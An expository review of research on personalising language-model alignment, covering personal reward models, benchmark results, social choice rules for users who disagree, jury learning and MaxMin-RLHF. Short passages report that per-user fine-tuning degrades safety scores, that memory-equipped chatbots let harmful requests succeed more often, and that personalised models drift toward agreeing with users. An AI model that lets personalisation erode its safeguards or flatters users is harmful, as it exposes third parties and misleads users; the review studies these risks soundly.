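In the first four rows, the models received no information about the user, so they could only pick the response that seemed better in general. These scores therefore measure how well a shared standard matches these users' criteria, not how well current models personalise, and the two agree about 70 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. The last row shows that the model can apply the criteria when it has them, which leaves a gap of more than 20 points for methods that try to infer them.

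Closing that gap is difficult. When Ma and colleagues added ten of the user's earlier posts to the reward model's input, accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to infer likely criteria from those posts, which restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the level reached without any posts. Personalised reward models trained on Chatbot Arena had mixed results. With Llama 3.2 3B as the base, a standard Bradley–Terry model beat GPO, VPL, PAL and a fourth personalised method in all three domains. With Llama 3.1 8B, GPO and VPL beat it in two of the three. Because each user has only one question, the benchmark can't measure how well a model learns from that user's labels.

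### From better predictions to better responses

All these figures measure how well a model predicts choices between existing responses. Users care about the responses they receive, and a model that ranks well may still be a poor guide for writing. Rezk and colleagues tested this with reward-guided decoding, in which the language model considers its most likely next words and picks the one with the highest value of

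log-probability of the word + λ × personal reward

where λ sets the influence of the reward. They measured three things for each method. The first was the reward model's pairwise accuracy. The second, policy accuracy, is the share of comparisons in which the combined score ranks the user's preferred response higher. The third was how closely newly written text resembled what the user had written.

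Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the methods agree. It is 1 if the rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. On Reddit TL;DR, tau between reward-model accuracy and policy accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. Ignoring ties, the method with the more accurate reward model had the higher policy accuracy in only 54 to 66 per cent of pairs. LoRe was an exception, with a reward model that was 83 per cent accurate and policy accuracy of about 81 per cent.

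For the third measure, they built a dataset called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. A system had to write a title for a paper, which was scored by its word overlap (ROUGE-1) with the author's own title. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Reward-model accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
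| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| PReF, another personalised method | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

The shared model and LoRe differ by 19 points in accuracy but by only 0.01 in ROUGE-1. Across all methods and model sizes, the rank correlation (tau) between reward-model accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative. Putting the user's earlier examples into the prompt worked best with models of 3 billion parameters or more, but did worse than no guidance with the smallest model.

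The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the crisis for the field that Rezk and colleagues describe. Nearly identical ROUGE-1 scores suggest that the reward seldom changed which word the system chose, in which case its accuracy could hardly matter. Reward-guided decoding also needs scores for unfinished sentences, while most reward models learn from complete responses. The dataset isn't a good test of taste, because each rejected title came from a paper on a similar subject, so a model could often find the right one by checking which title fitted the abstract. The examples in the prompt also included the user's own titles, which a language model can imitate without learning why the user prefers them.

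Choosing among complete responses avoids the problem with unfinished sentences. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model write many responses to each prompt and compared ways of choosing one. When they chose by overlap with the user's own text, results improved as the number of responses grew, so good candidates were available. When they chose with any of four general reward models, the improvement soon stopped. A much smaller ranking model, which uses the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and each response, beat all four on nine datasets. This suggests that personal scores can improve responses if the models that produce them are trained to choose among complete responses. But the ranking model was trained on text overlap and judged mainly by the same measure, which the general reward models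 weren't trained to predict. Overlap is also an imperfect measure of what people want, because they don't always want to read what they would have written themselves.

Ma, Gao and colleagues used six general reward models to choose among 16 responses, and then to train a small language model. They report that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts the quality of the results, but the rank correlations were 0.26 for choosing and 0.37 for training. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best results in both tests. The researchers also trained without the penalty that keeps a language model near its original behaviour, and some of the language models collapsed. After training with one reward model that was 63 per cent accurate on arts questions, the language model's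 score on users' criteria in that domain fell from 0.123 to 0.007.

Human ratings are rarer. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) gave five language models facts about real chatbot users and asked for personalised answers. Three annotators rated 54.6 per cent of these answers as no better than generic ones. Language models acting as judges gave higher ratings than the annotators, and some rewarded answers for mentioning the user's interests even when this added nothing. Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings produced scores that correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, but the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325, so there was little agreement for a model to learn. The annotators were also guessing what strangers would prefer, and the questions came from a separate dataset, not from the users themselves.

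The best evidence that personalisation can please the user is still Pădurean and colleagues' test of UserAlign, in which users judged the final answers themselves and usually preferred the personalised one to the chatbot's default. The test didn't include a shared model trained on other people's comparisons, so part of this gain may not have required personalisation.

### The personalisation tax

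A reward model fitted to one user may lose general abilities, a loss that Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model trained for safety and reasoning, fine-tuned it separately for each user, and tested it on RewardBench before and after. Scores hardly changed for users from Reddit TL;DR, but performance on safety and reasoning fell by up to 20 per cent for users from P-SOUPS and PersonalLLM, where the models learned much more about individual users.

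The result has two possible explanations. Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so it can damage abilities unrelated to the user's preferences. The preferences may also conflict with safety, for example if the user likes detailed answers to every request. Dong and colleagues measured the loss only for individually fine-tuned models, so their results don't separate the two explanations. Methods that leave the shared model unchanged and fit a few weights for each user should avoid damaging unrelated abilities, but not the conflict between preferences and safety.

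Personalisation can weaken safety without any training. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) tested chatbots that store memories of earlier conversations. In most categories of harm, harmful requests succeeded more often with these chatbots than with the same models without memory, even though the memories contained nothing harmful. The effect was smallest in a system that stored abstract summaries and large in two that kept detailed records.

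*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that personalisation often raises risk scores, but that the same behaviour can be welcome in one setting and unwelcome in another. A higher score therefore does not always mean harm to the user. For example, matching a user's mood may comfort someone who wants company but get in the way when they ask a factual question.

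### Keeping safety separate

The usual way to address the safety risks of personalisation is to personalise only some of the standards for a model's responses. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, proposes letting users decide on tone, length, format and level of expertise. It proposes adding safeguards for value-laden and emotionally charged topics, and applying the same rules to everyone on factual accuracy, safety-critical information and harm to third parties.

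One way to do this is to keep a fixed shared safety score beside the personal one, as Barreto and colleagues suggested with their handmade features. The result depends on how the system combines the two scores. Suppose a harmful answer has a personal score of 4 and a safety score of −3, and a refusal scores 0 on both. If the system adds the scores, it chooses the harmful answer, 1 to 0. If it first discards every response with a safety score below −1, it chooses the refusal, however high the harmful answer's personal score is.

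The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Siththaranjan and colleagues' test with jailbreak prompts suggests that a separate safety score can preserve distinctions that a combined score loses. But the test didn't include personal scores, and Dong and colleagues didn't check whether a fixed safety score would have prevented the losses they found. A safety score also can't restore lost reasoning ability.

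A fixed standard can be too lax as well as too strict. *SafeCRS* (2026), a paper on systems that recommend products or films in conversation, argues that safety rules for the whole population ignore individual sensitivities, such as a user's wish to avoid horror. A shared minimum standard can accommodate these sensitivities if users may add restrictions but not remove any, though someone still has to set that minimum.

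### An experiment that would settle the question

No study has yet compared the approaches by following real people from the first label they give to the responses they receive. Such an experiment could recruit several hundred people, ask each to judge 150 pairs of responses, and show them 30 of those pairs again a week later. Researchers could then measure, rather than assume, how consistent each person is and therefore how much personalisation could help.

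The researchers would then train every method on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model. The shared model's training data would have to include the new users' comparisons, since otherwise the personalised models would win partly because they had more data. The researchers could repeat the training with 10, 30 and 100 comparisons from each person to find how many personalisation needs to improve on the shared model. They should also give each participant responses chosen by a model fitted to somebody else. If participants liked these as much as responses chosen by their own model, the gain would come from the additional training and not from fitting the model to the user.

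Finally, the same participants would choose between responses from the shared and personalised models without knowing which was which. If people preferred the personalised response 53 per cent of the time, the researchers would need about 2,200 choices to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each person made several. The researchers would also run the safety and reasoning tests on every personalised model, with and without a fixed safety score, and report the results for the worst-affected users as well as the average.

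## Decisions that bind users who disagree

Whether personal models can resolve a disagreement depends on whom the decision affects. A forum can give every reader a personal filter, but it still has to decide which comments to delete for everybody.

### Three kinds of decision

Some decisions affect only the user they are made for. If Ana's filter hides sarcastic comments and Ben's shows them, each gets the feed they want. Their classifiers give the same comment opposite labels, and nobody has to decide which label is right.

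Other decisions apply to all users. When a moderator deletes a comment, it disappears for both Ana and Ben, so there has to be a rule for combining their opposite judgments into one decision. A chatbot's default behaviour is also a shared decision, because new users get it before they have labelled anything.

The third case is a private request that harms somebody else. A user might ask a chatbot for a message that will frighten a former partner into silence. A personal reward model that had learned this user's preferences perfectly would give the most frightening draft the highest score. More labels from the user wouldn't help, because the recipient hasn't labelled anything. Dong and colleagues found that fitting a model to one user can weaken its safeguards, but the user's and the recipient's interests would conflict even if personalisation left those safeguards intact.

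*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts with the people a system affects, a wider group than its users. Some of them, such as small children, can't easily give feedback and need someone to speak for them.

The cases can overlap. A filter that hides a threat from its target seems like a private decision, but everyone else can still see the threat, and the target may miss a warning.

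### Five users and three options

A forum has to choose a policy on insults. It can leave them up (X), hide them behind a warning (Y) or delete them (Z). Three users score these options 10, 9 and 5, and the other two score them 0, 3 and 4. Under the Borda count, an option earns 2 points from each user who ranks it first and 1 from each who ranks it second.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the three | 10 | 9 | 5 |
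| Score from each of the two | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| First places | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Borda count | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Average score | 6.0 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 3 | 4 |

X wins under majority rule and under the Borda count, which also gives the ranking that pooled Bradley–Terry training produces. Many developers first replace the judgments on each pair of responses with a majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise contests they win, which again puts X first. The argument for these rules is that everyone counts equally and nobody has to say how strongly they feel. But X has the worst possible score for two of the five users, and the other three like Y almost as much as X.

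Y has the highest average. Moving from X to Y takes 1 point from each of the three users and gives 3 points to each of the other two, so the gains outweigh the losses. The usual objection is that small gains to enough people can outweigh any harm to a few. If an insult gave a thousand readers 1 point of amusement each and its target 500 points of hurt, leaving it up would produce a higher average than removing it.

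Z has the highest minimum score, since nobody rates it below 4. A defender of this rule judges a policy by the person it treats worst, who in this case may be the target of the insults. But moving from Y to Z takes 4 points from each of the three users to give only 1 point to each of the two. The rule also gives great power to anyone who dislikes everything. If a sixth user scored the options 0, 1 and 0, Y would win because of that person's single point.

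Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, put these rules on one scale. They first learn a reward function for each user, then combine the users' scores for an option with the formula

combined score = (1/α) × log(average of exp(α × score))

The developer chooses α. Setting it to 0 gives the ordinary average, very negative values give a result close to the lowest score, and very positive values give a result close to the highest. In the example, Z wins if α is below about −0.57, Y wins if it is between about −0.57 and 0.09, and X wins if it is higher.

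Park and colleagues defend the formula with six conditions from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. One of these, the Pigou–Dalton principle, favours narrowing the gap between a better-off and a worse-off person when their total stays the same. Positive values of α violate this principle. With α = 1, for example, scores of 10 and 0 combine to 9.3, while two scores of 5 combine to 5. Zero and all negative values of α remain allowed, so the conditions can't be used to choose between Y and Z.

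As with average utility, one anonymous comparison per person doesn't give a developer enough information to protect the worst-off users. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person are enough under some further assumptions.

### What voting rules can't do

Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 showing that, with three or more options, any rule that uses only individual rankings to produce a collective one must make one person a dictator if it meets four conditions. As Conitzer and colleagues list them, the rule must work for any set of rankings, produce a complete and consistent order, follow any unanimous preference, and rank any two options based only on how people rank those two.

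The Borda count fails the last demand. Suppose the forum adds a fourth option, Y′, a slightly worse version of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. First place now earns 3 points, so X has 9 and Y has 10. Y wins, although nobody has changed how they rank X against Y.

Near-copies of this kind are common in training data for language models, because a model can write the same answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This keeps the scores stable when someone adds a near-copy, but the developer has to decide when two responses count as close.

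Majority rule has a different weakness. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters.

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third | C | B | A | B | A |

A beats B by 12 votes to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so whichever option is chosen, a majority prefers another. C wins under the Borda count. A wins under instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes (C) and then compares the other two. B wins under ranked pairs, which ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle (A over B).

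Nash learning, a training method that looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats, would give B 64 per cent of the time, A 27 per cent and C 9 per cent. A chatbot that answers the same question thousands of times can use such a mix, but a moderator who has to delete a comment or leave it up could apply one only by choosing at random.

### Scores have no common unit

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of preferences as well as their order. Personal reward models seem to provide this information, because they score every option for every user. A developer could train five of these models and average their scores.

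Each user's model learns only from that user's choices. A Bradley–Terry score has no fixed zero, and its unit reflects how consistently the person chooses, not how much they care, so someone who is badly hurt by insults but labels carelessly gets small score differences. Users are also never asked to weigh their own gain against another person's loss.

In the forum example, suppose one point on the two users' scale is worth k points on the other three users' scale. X then has the highest average if k is below 0.5, Y if it is between 0.5 and 6, and Z if it is above 6. The comparisons can't determine k, so the developer has to assume a value. A developer who averages the raw scores is assuming that k is 1.

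The zero point of each user's scores doesn't affect which option has the highest average, but it can affect which option wins under the worst-off rule. Adding 5 to all the scores from the two users leaves every Bradley–Terry probability unchanged, but changes the worst-off rule's winner from Z to Y. Adding 10 instead changes the winner to X.

Nash welfare, which multiplies the users' scores together, avoids the problem of units because k multiplies every option's product by the same factor. Y wins in the example, with a product of 6,561 against 2,000 for Z and 0 for X. This rule also needs a meaningful zero, since adding 20 to the two users' scores makes X the winner. Letting users reject every response, as Rho and Lee did, would give zero a meaning, but users would still differ on what is acceptable.

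A common fix is to rescale everyone's scores to run from 0 to 10. The three users' scores become 10, 8 and 0, and the two users' become 0, 7.5 and 10. Y then wins under both the average and the worst-off rule. But rescaling assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so a user who finds the insults mildly annoying counts as much as the person being insulted.

### Users who misreport

Once a rule combines users' reports, some of them can gain by lying. The table shows how this could happen in the forum example.

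| Rule | Honest winner | False report | New winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | X | The two users both rank Y above Z | Y |
| Average | Y | One of the three scores Y at 5 instead of 9 | X |
| Worst-off | Z | One of the three scores Z at 2 instead of 5 | Y |

Each lie gets the liars an option they prefer. Simple majority rule is safe here because three of the five users put X first, and the other two can't change that.

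Park and colleagues give an example in which users state opinions as percentages. One user gives the first of two answers 60 per cent, and all the others give it 20 per cent. The combining rule takes the lowest figure for each answer and rescales the results to total 100, which gives the first answer 33 per cent. If the one user claims 87 per cent instead of 60, the first answer gets the 60 per cent that this user wanted, however many users disagree.

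Park and colleagues propose a remedy from auction theory. Each user pays a charge equal to the loss that their report causes to everyone else. In the forum example, one user could make X win the average by lowering their score for Y to 5. The other four would then get a total of 20 points instead of 24, so the user would pay 4 points to gain 1. An honest report would carry no charge, because Y would have won without this user. Park and colleagues prove that with charges of this kind, each user does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report.

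Charging users requires a common unit, which the scores lack. A charge in money deters a poor user more than a rich one, and a charge in points works only if points mean the same to everybody. It's also unclear who would collect the charge. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could tax the people who give feedback, or that a company could adjust their pay, but neither idea suits unpaid users who rate answers while they chat. Park and colleagues proved their results but didn't test them on people, and their experiment on combining scores used three measures of summary quality in place of users who disagree.

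### Juries of predicted users

Personal classifiers can also be inputs to a shared decision. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) uses them this way for toxic comments.

1. A model learns to predict the toxicity rating, from 0 to 4, that each annotator in a dataset would give to a comment. It uses the text, the annotator's identity and the groups they belong to.
2. The operator allocates the seats on a jury of twelve, for example six to women and six to men.
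3. The system draws 100 juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The median of the 100 averages is the verdict. A comment counts as toxic if the verdict is 1 or more.

The dataset contains 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators. The model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average on held-out comments. A model given no information about the annotator was off by 0.90, and one given only the annotator's groups was off by 0.81. The improvement was largest for Black annotators, for whom the average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

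Even after the jurors are chosen, someone must still decide how to combine their ratings. If eight jurors rate a comment 0 and four rate it 3, the average is 1 and the comment counts as toxic, whereas a majority vote would clear it eight to four.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries and could analyse those from 16. These juries gave non-white people 2.9 times the representation they had in the dataset, and non-binary people 31.5 times. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments, mostly ones that divided annotators more. The standard classifier was a different and less accurate model, so some verdicts would probably have changed with any jury. The experiment shows that the choice of jurors may matter, but not that the new verdicts were better.

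One objection is that the operator can pack the jury. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that ordinary training also favours some people's labels, but without anyone noticing, and they want platforms to publish the makeup of their juries so that others can challenge it. Their system can help by finding the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

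Fleisig and colleagues, whose toxicity model used annotators' survey answers, warn that an operator may not realise which group a comment is aimed at, or may pick jurors who confirm the operator's own view. Their system instead predicts which group a comment targets and how members of that group would rate it. If it misidentifies the target, it predicts the wrong group's ratings. Even so, it improved predictions of the targeted group's ratings by 22 per cent over a model that ignores individual annotators. The design also relies on a moral judgment that the people a comment targets are usually the best judges of whether it is harmful.

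Unlike real jurors, predicted jurors also never see the comment, discuss it with one another or agree to serve. A platform could still say that "the jury" had decided, and Gordon and colleagues warn against using the method to avoid blame. They also warn that a diverse jury may depend on sensitive facts about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, which an attacker might be able to recover from the system.

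### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies the worst-off rule to groups of users. The method sorts people into a chosen number of groups, each with its own reward model. It repeatedly assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, then retrains each model on its group's choices. Once the groups stop changing, language model training begins. Each round finds the group with the lowest average score for the current responses and adjusts the language model to raise that score.

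They justify this with what they call an impossibility result for pooled training. The main idea is easy to see in the earlier 60/40 example of short and long answers. The pooled choice rate for the short answer, 57.4 per cent, is 38 points too low for the majority and 57 points too high for the minority. With two groups, the error for each is

difference between the groups × the other group's share

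so it is largest for small groups with unusual preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues derive from this a minimum loss that each such group suffers when a developer trains a language model on pooled scores.

The theorem is narrower than its name suggests. No single policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite things. MaxMin-RLHF also produces a single policy, so the conflict remains, and the method can only change which group is served worse.

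In a first experiment, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Pooled training produced positive reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This was an easy case, because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated three pairs of groups with different tastes. In one pair, a pooled reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70.4 per cent accuracy when the groups were the same size, but only 42.0 per cent, worse than guessing, when the first group was ten times larger. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained language model's answers to the original model's, for the first and second group in each pair.

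| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Pooled, equal groups | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Pooled, first group ten times larger | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF beat the unbalanced pooled model by 10 to 15 points for the second group. However, it seems to have learned its reward models from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row its lead is 2 to 8 points, and with 50 test prompts each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points.

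The developer must also choose the number of groups. If there are two, a person whose tastes match neither is still assigned to one, and the rule protects that group's average rather than that person.

### A separate world for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy proposes avoiding aggregation by having a future AI system give each person their own simulated world, run according to that person's values. Nobody would have to compromise, because no decisions would be shared. The proposal assumes that the system can already work out what each person wants.

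Giving each person their own simulated world is meant to make every shared decision private, but people also have preferences about each other. Someone may want their friends to be real, or may object to cruelty wherever it happens. If the inhabitants of a simulated world could suffer, carrying out a cruel owner's wishes would harm others, just as a threatening message does. All the worlds would run on the same physical computers, so people would still have to agree on how to divide the computing power and who controls it.

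A defender can reply that people could visit one another's worlds or choose to share one, and that arguing about computing power is easier than arguing about how everyone should live. But people who share a world need a rule for settling disputes, and a ban on cruelty in private worlds would have to bind everyone.

### Limits on personalisation

Even when a decision looks private, its effects can add up. Halpern and colleagues report concerns that personalised models narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. A user who rewards answers that agree with them gets a model that agrees more often. They then see fewer objections and have a narrower range of answers to label. If this happened to millions of people who began with different views, they could end up with little common ground.

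A shared model can also narrow people's views. Halpern and colleagues describe "preference collapse", in which strong training on a single score amplifies majority opinions and makes responses less varied. Experiments on datasets such as PRISM and Reddit TL;DR can't show whether the risk of losing minority views is greater than the risk of personalisation driving people apart. They measure which responses people prefer, not how their opinions change over months of use.

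On contested questions, developers can avoid both extremes by training several models on different groups' preferences. They can then show the user an answer from each model or combine the answers into a statement that most people could accept. Halpern and colleagues list both options in their 2026 review. A personal model could still set the length and tone of the response.

In *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that personalisation could give individuals more useful answers and greater autonomy, but could also lead to over-reliance and loss of privacy. Across society, it could better serve people whom a common standard overlooks, at the risk of polarisation and malicious use. They propose three tiers of limits, in which the law sets the outer limits, companies may add their own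 restrictions, and users personalise the model within what remains. A user could then ask for blunt or one-sided answers but not for help with a crime.

It is harder to decide who should set these limits. Legislators answer to voters, but laws change slowly and differ between countries, and a government could use such laws to silence its critics. Companies can act faster, but they profit from keeping users engaged and nobody elects them. Users can accept risks for themselves but not for the other people their requests affect.

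Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a developer could involve the wider public by consulting a representative sample, as citizens' assemblies do, or by letting people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Another approach is to give the model a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list also has to combine the views of people who disagree, and that someone has to interpret it when two principles conflict.

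Limits on personalisation apply to everyone, so setting them is itself a collective decision. If five assembly members scored loose, moderate and strict limits the way the forum's users scored X, Y and Z, they would have to agree on a voting rule before choosing a limit.
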